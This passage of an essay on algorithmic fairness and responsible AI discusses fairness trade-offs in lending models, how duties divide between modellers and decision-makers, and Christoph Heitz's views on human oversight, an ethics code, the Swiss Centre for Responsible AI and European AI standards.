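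Baumann and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated population in which a repaid loan earned 7 and a default cost 3. One group was ten times as large as the other and less likely to repay. The lender would have lost many profitable loans by raising the standard for the large group, so it was cheaper to lower the repayment rate in the small group by excluding its best applicants. In another simulation, with groups of equal size, the lender kept ordinary minimum thresholds but set a higher one for the disadvantaged group. The researchers consider this second result likely in practice.

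Full sufficiency does not necessarily lead a lender to exclude the best applicants, but if a solution exists, the most profitable one treats people unfairly within all except one group. The lender might, for example, have to toss a coin to decide which of the qualified applicants get a loan. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review of the field, similarly reports that strict parity between groups often requires treating similar individuals differently. A regulator who imposes predictive parity would therefore also need a rule against passing over better applicants within a group.

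### Who is responsible, and for what

These results concern decision rules, which the builder of the prediction model often does not choose. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023; journal version 2024) therefore divides the duties between these two roles. In their view, a prediction model on its own is neither fair nor unfair, and COMPAS, for example, creates discrimination only when judges act on its scores.

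The decision-maker must choose the fairness criterion and is responsible for fair decisions, but needs the right information to make them. At a minimum, the decision-maker tells the modeller what to predict and which groups matter. The modeller delivers the model along with its performance, a way to convert its scores into correct probabilities for each group, and the distribution of these probabilities in each group. The decision-maker needs the distributions to calculate how a pair of thresholds would affect approvals and profits. A model that only outputs "will repay" or "will default" is of little use because it has a threshold built in.

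The division also matters once the system is in use. If a change in interest rates moves the bank's threshold, a system that was fair may become unfair. A modeller can build fairness into the model, but only if the decision-maker commits in advance to a fixed decision rule. Scantamburlo and colleagues leave aside the philosophical view that a belief about someone can be unjust even if nobody acts on it.

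In the same year, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), who had helped develop the earlier framework, revised its link to distributive justice. The framework had applied patterns such as equality directly to the average benefits of groups. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* argues that this is too simplistic, because most theories of justice are about individuals. No real system gives every individual exactly what he or she should get. The three researchers therefore propose an approach they call "approximate justice", which tests how far individuals are from the just distribution and whether these deviations affect some groups more than others. Group fairness criteria are suited only to the second test.

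In one of their examples, all the students in a class deserve a B, but a biased teacher gives a C to everyone in a small minority. Most grades are right, so the grading may pass the first test, but it fails the second. A bank clerk who tosses a coin for each loan application has the opposite problem, because he treats groups equally but turns down many people who would repay.

The change also affects the calculations. Suppose justice requires everyone to have at least 10 units of some benefit. In one group, half the people get 30 and half get nothing, while everyone in the other group gets 15. Both groups average 15, which satisfies the earlier framework's test. Under the new approach, one counts the people below 10, who make up half of the first group and none of the second. The two tests can also conflict, since a change that brings more people up to 10 may widen the gap between groups.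 Hertweck, Heitz and Loi regard how to balance them as another moral choice.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) limits the second test too. It proves that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, because two groups can match on every item and still differ in ways the list does not cover. Approximate fairness remains possible, with some loss of predictive power.

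## Putting responsible AI into practice

The fairness research left several moral choices open, such as who has an equal claim to a loan and how much profit a fair rule may cost. Heitz has also worked on how companies and public bodies can make these choices, through a code of ethics, a competence centre and European standards. He explained his views in two interviews, ZHAW's *Complete freedom of research is an illusion* (2023) and ICTjournal's *Un humain qui clique sur ‹confirmer› ne constitue pas encore un contrôle* (2026). The second is a French adaptation of a German interview for the October 2026 issue of the Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche.

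### Who decides what is fair

Heitz calls AI responsible if the people who develop and use it consider its effects on people and society as well as efficiency and profit. They must be able to justify their design choices. Humans must also keep control of important decisions, and it must be clear who is responsible for them.

When ICTjournal asked who decides what counts as fair, Heitz answered, "Certainly not the technicians and computer scientists!" In his view, the law sets minimum requirements, such as the ban on discrimination. Beyond these, the organisation that uses the system should decide, ideally together with the people affected. The engineers' task is to make the choice visible and show its consequences.

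His example in the 2023 interview was a tool that helps to distribute money in healthcare. It could spread resources equally, or according to need so that women have the same chance of recovery as men. An engineer can calculate the results of each option without knowing which one is right. Suppose that a clinic has 1,200 hours of therapy for 100 men and 100 women, and that each hour raises a man's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points and a woman's by 5. If everyone gets 6 hours, 60 men and 30 women recover. If men get 4 hours each and women 8, 40 of each recover. The most people, 110, would recover if each man got 10 hours and each woman 2, but only 10 of them would be women.

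In 2023 Heitz left the final decision to management, which should choose the "consequences and risks the company is happy to bear". By 2026 he also mentioned legitimacy and the people affected. This is an improvement, because the company does not bear all the risks. If a bank rejects an applicant who would have repaid a loan, it loses some interest, but the applicant may lose the chance to start a business. But Heitz says only that organisations should "ideally" involve the people affected. If a bank stays within the law but does not consult them, they have no say in which idea of fairness it adopts.

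Heitz argued in 2023 that companies have a direct interest in protecting social values because the whole industry depends on this in the long term. The essay *Wenn die KI-Konzerne nach Regeln rufen* (2026), by the newsletter Think Ordo!, points to a difficulty with arguments of this kind. A single AI developer can take more time over safety tests, but it can hardly count on its competitors to do the same. Banks could face the same problem if fair lending costs one bank money but the resulting public trust benefits all of them, since each would prefer the others to pay. The industry's shared interest is therefore a better argument for common rules than for relying on each company's own judgement.

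### When human control is real

Heitz gave ICTjournal several reasons why people can feel unfairly treated even when a fairness criterion has been carefully chosen. Most criteria compare group averages, while the people affected look at their own case. Common methods of fair design are often too technical and pay too little attention to how decisions affect people. Predicting a crime also raises different moral demands from predicting loan repayment. Finally, statistical criteria hardly cover procedure, meaning whether people can be heard, contest a decision or find out how it was made.

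A human decision-maker could help with the last of these, but only if they have real influence. The interview's title translates as "A human who clicks 'confirm' does not yet constitute control". The earlier example of a lender who earns 10 from a repaid loan and loses 90 from a default shows why. Suppose the lender's system recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, half of whom would repay, and a clerk has to confirm each refusal.

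If the clerk sees only the system's recommendation, she cannot tell the good payers from the others. If she overruled half of the refusals at random, the bank would lend to 250 good payers and 250 defaulters and lose 20,000. The best she can do for the bank is to confirm every recommendation, which gives the same result as having no clerk. Telling her to be more critical would not help, because she has no information with which to judge the recommendations.

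Now suppose she can talk to the applicants. She finds 300 of the 500 good payers and approves 25 people who default. The bank earns 3,000 and loses 2,250, a net gain of 750. If she found only 150 good payers and made the same 25 mistakes, the bank would lose 750 overall. Human oversight can make decisions worse as well as better, even when the person has time, information and the authority to overrule the system. An organisation has to check the results of the human's decisions as well as the system's.

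Besides any profit it brings, a conversation with the clerk gives applicants a chance to be heard, which they may value even if the answer is still no. A bank that cares about this might accept some loss, but it should know how large the loss is.

*Mensch und KI gemeinsam besser*, a white paper from the Swiss university of applied sciences FHNW, attributes typical problems in cooperation between people and AI to differences between human and artificial intelligence. It also discusses what people need from AI to make decisions, keep learning, trust the system and stay motivated. These needs matter for the clerk too. If she rarely finds a reason to overrule the system, she may stop looking for one, and after some years she may no longer be able to judge an application without the system's help.

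The 2026 interview also covers how companies can check the explanations that AI systems give, which can sound plausible and still be wrong. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses an applicant and gives his low income as the reason. The bank can test this explanation by entering the same application with a higher income. If the system still refuses him at every realistic income, the explanation is at best incomplete, and he would waste his time looking for a better-paid job before reapplying. The test cannot rule out that a higher income matters in combination with something else, such as a longer period of employment. But it takes little effort, and a clerk who relies on the explanations needs to know how often they fail it.

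### Designing for more than the task

Human review comes only after the developers have decided what the system does. In ZHAW's *Shaping AI responsibly*, Heitz says he wants future systems to be "designed responsibly and holistically, rather than being trained solely to perform a specific task". The article also covers effects beyond the individual decision, such as the influence of recommendation algorithms on political debate and the energy use of data centres.

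A project on "pro-human AI design" addresses this wider question. Heitz works on it with Professor Thilo Stadelmann of ZHAW's Centre for Artificial Intelligence, master's student Rebekka von Wartburg and advisers from the humanities. The project starts from experience with social media, where, according to ZHAW, people began to write in ways that attract likes and to use their own likes to promote an agenda, and after 15 years society had split into groups that could hardly talk to each other. Other researchers responded with "pro-social" design, such as a button that shows users what they have in common with people who think differently. Heitz and his colleagues see similar potential in AI.

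The comparison is useful because likes did what their designers intended. Testing whether the button worked would not have revealed how it changed the way people write. It is harder to show that such features divided society, since political division has many other causes. But if a small feature can change the habits of many users, AI developers already have a reason to study those habits as well as the system's output.

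### What researchers are responsible for

Heitz applies a similar standard to his own profession. In the 2023 interview he said that researchers in basic science can claim that they only produce knowledge and that others are responsible for its use. He does not think this excuse works in the same way at a university of applied sciences, where he believes researchers should ask in every project what will happen once their results are out in the world.

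Researchers should also negotiate a project's aims with the partner company before it starts, so that the aims are compatible with their own values. Companies want to earn money and do not think first about social effects, which Heitz called one of the main problems in his field. He also named power structures and uncertain funding as threats to the university's independence. In his experience, companies take researchers seriously when they point out risks, though he was speaking of companies that had already chosen to work with a university.

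Karin Nordström, president of the ZHAW Ethics Committee, said in the same interview that complete freedom of research is an illusion. Her committee, then a year old, mainly protected people who take part in studies, for example by checking that they had received clear information and given their consent. It did not yet deal with the effects of AI on people. A project could therefore treat its participants well and still produce a loan system that harms applicants who never took part in the study. Much depended on the researchers' own judgement.

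ZHAW also asked Heitz about calls by prominent technology industry figures to stop AI research because of its risks. He rejected moratoria because they would prevent good results as well as bad ones, and said he saw no need for bans. Instead, he wanted an obligation to design technical solutions to do as little harm as possible.

In September 2026, according to Think Ordo!, OpenAI called for binding safety rules for the most powerful systems, including common standards for when to slow or halt development. A few days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that development had to slow down so that control over AI could keep pace with its capabilities. Heitz's 2023 argument is strongest against a general stop to research, which would also block a better hospital tool. It is weaker against a pause limited to the most powerful systems and to agreed conditions. His alternative also assumes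 that developers know how to limit the harm. They often do for a loan system, but Amodei is concerned that they may not for the most capable AI.

### A code and its limits

The data innovation alliance began working on ethics in 2017. Heitz recalled that data protection had been the main ethical issue in digitalisation until about 2015. He described as a wake-up call the role of the data analysis firm Cambridge Analytica in the US election that Donald Trump won, because it showed that much more was at stake. The alliance formed a group of ethics experts to write a code for handling data. The code was meant to keep the use of data and AI from damaging values such as freedom, autonomy and social justice.

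The alliance published the code in 2020, and Swico, the trade association of the Swiss digital industry, adopted it. The code is organized into four steps, from collecting data to using it in a product or service. This order is practical because different problems arise at each step. A bank that wants to use account histories in lending must first ask whether customers agreed to this. Once it has the data, it must decide who may see them. During the analysis, it can test whether the model gives wrong probabilities for one group, and when it uses the model, it needs a way for refused applicants to object.

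General principles are hard to apply, however. *Wie Schweizer Firmen KI verantwortungsbewusst einsetzen*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), argues that frameworks for ethical AI set out what companies should achieve but not how. For instance, an IT specialist who has to make a new system transparent does not know whether every decision needs an explanation or a general description is enough. Nor does the specialist know who should get the explanation, or whether to provide it before, during or after use. With a code organised by steps, the specialist can see when to ask these questions, but someone still has to answer them.

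A voluntary code also has no effect on companies that ignore it. In *KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt*, Reto Heimann reports that Angela Müller, a prominent advocate of AI regulation, attributes Switzerland's slow progress on such rules to intensive lobbying. If she is right, companies that want to avoid a law could even cite a voluntary code as proof that no law is needed. Heitz expects the law to set the minimum and ethics to guide what organisations do beyond it, and he does not use the code to argue against legislation.

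In 2024 he published an article on discrimination law with Florent Thouvenin, a law professor at the University of Zurich. Lawyers and data scientists need each other in this area because a data scientist cannot tell from a legal ban on discrimination alone which of several conflicting statistical criteria a loan system must meet, and a lawyer cannot judge the system without knowing which of them it violates.

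Heitz also helped build a European network for such exchanges. The European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness brought together 48 researchers in 2022, and he chairs the association behind it.

### The Swiss Centre for Responsible AI

The Swiss Centre for Responsible AI (SCRAI) advises companies and public administrations. DIZH, the digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, funded its launch. According to DIZH's *Swiss Centre for Responsible AI (SCRAI)*, the centre grew out of a proposal called "AI Bridge". The founding team included Heitz, Thouvenin and Ricardo Chavarriaga, who leads research on responsible AI at ZHAW's Centre for Artificial Intelligence.

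Four universities contribute different expertise. ZHAW is responsible for the technical side and the University of Zurich for the law. The Zurich University of Teacher Education studies employees' attitudes and how teams work with AI, and the Zurich University of the Arts contributes design and the users' point of view. A bank that wanted to give its clerks real control over loan decisions could need all four to find out what the model can and cannot predict, what the law requires, whether the clerks dare to overrule the system, and whether their screens show the right information.

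SCRAI began work in October 2025 with an event on the gap between theory and practice. According to DIZH's *Launch of the Swiss Center for Responsible AI* (2025), the speakers came from the Canton of Zurich, Swiss Post and the software company Liip. The centre helps organisations develop an AI strategy and set up rules and procedures for using AI. It has since become an independent association, with Ivo Ruckstuhl as director.

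Heitz told ZHAW that "the need is considerable" among banks, insurers, platform providers and public bodies. He has an interest in this being true because he is on SCRAI's management board, but SATW's *Responsible AI* also recommends the centre to small and medium-sized companies as a source of governance frameworks. SATW expects responsible AI to save these companies money on assessments and bring their products to market faster.

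The centre's two aims can conflict. ZHAW presents SCRAI's strategy advice as a way to help smaller companies adopt AI successfully, including by finding where it creates business value. But sometimes the responsible advice will be not to use AI for a certain decision, or to accept a less profitable system. Heitz's warning about research partners also applies here, because SCRAI would find such advice harder to give if it came to depend on fees from the organisations it advises.

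### European standards

A technical standard can reach a whole industry, unlike a centre's advice, which reaches one organisation at a time. The EU's AI Act, which is gradually coming into force, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose to people. Many of its requirements are too general for engineers to apply directly, so the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are translating them into technical standards through a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. Heitz is a member of the Swiss working group.

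ZHAW announced that about 100 committee members would come to Winterthur in October 2026 for their annual plenary meeting. Heitz said that the standards are meant to "put into practice exactly what we aim to achieve" in his research and at SCRAI. They could answer some questions that SATW says existing frameworks leave open, such as what a company must explain and to whom. They would also reduce the disadvantage a careful company faces when its competitors do less.

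Heitz argues that technical experts should not decide questions of justice, which limits what a standards committee should do about fairness. A committee that required every lender to approve the same share of good payers in each group would be deciding such a question for all of them. A standard could instead require each lender to name its fairness criterion, justify it and publish the results for each group. Lenders could still choose a poor criterion, but applicants, courts and legislators could see the choice and challenge it.
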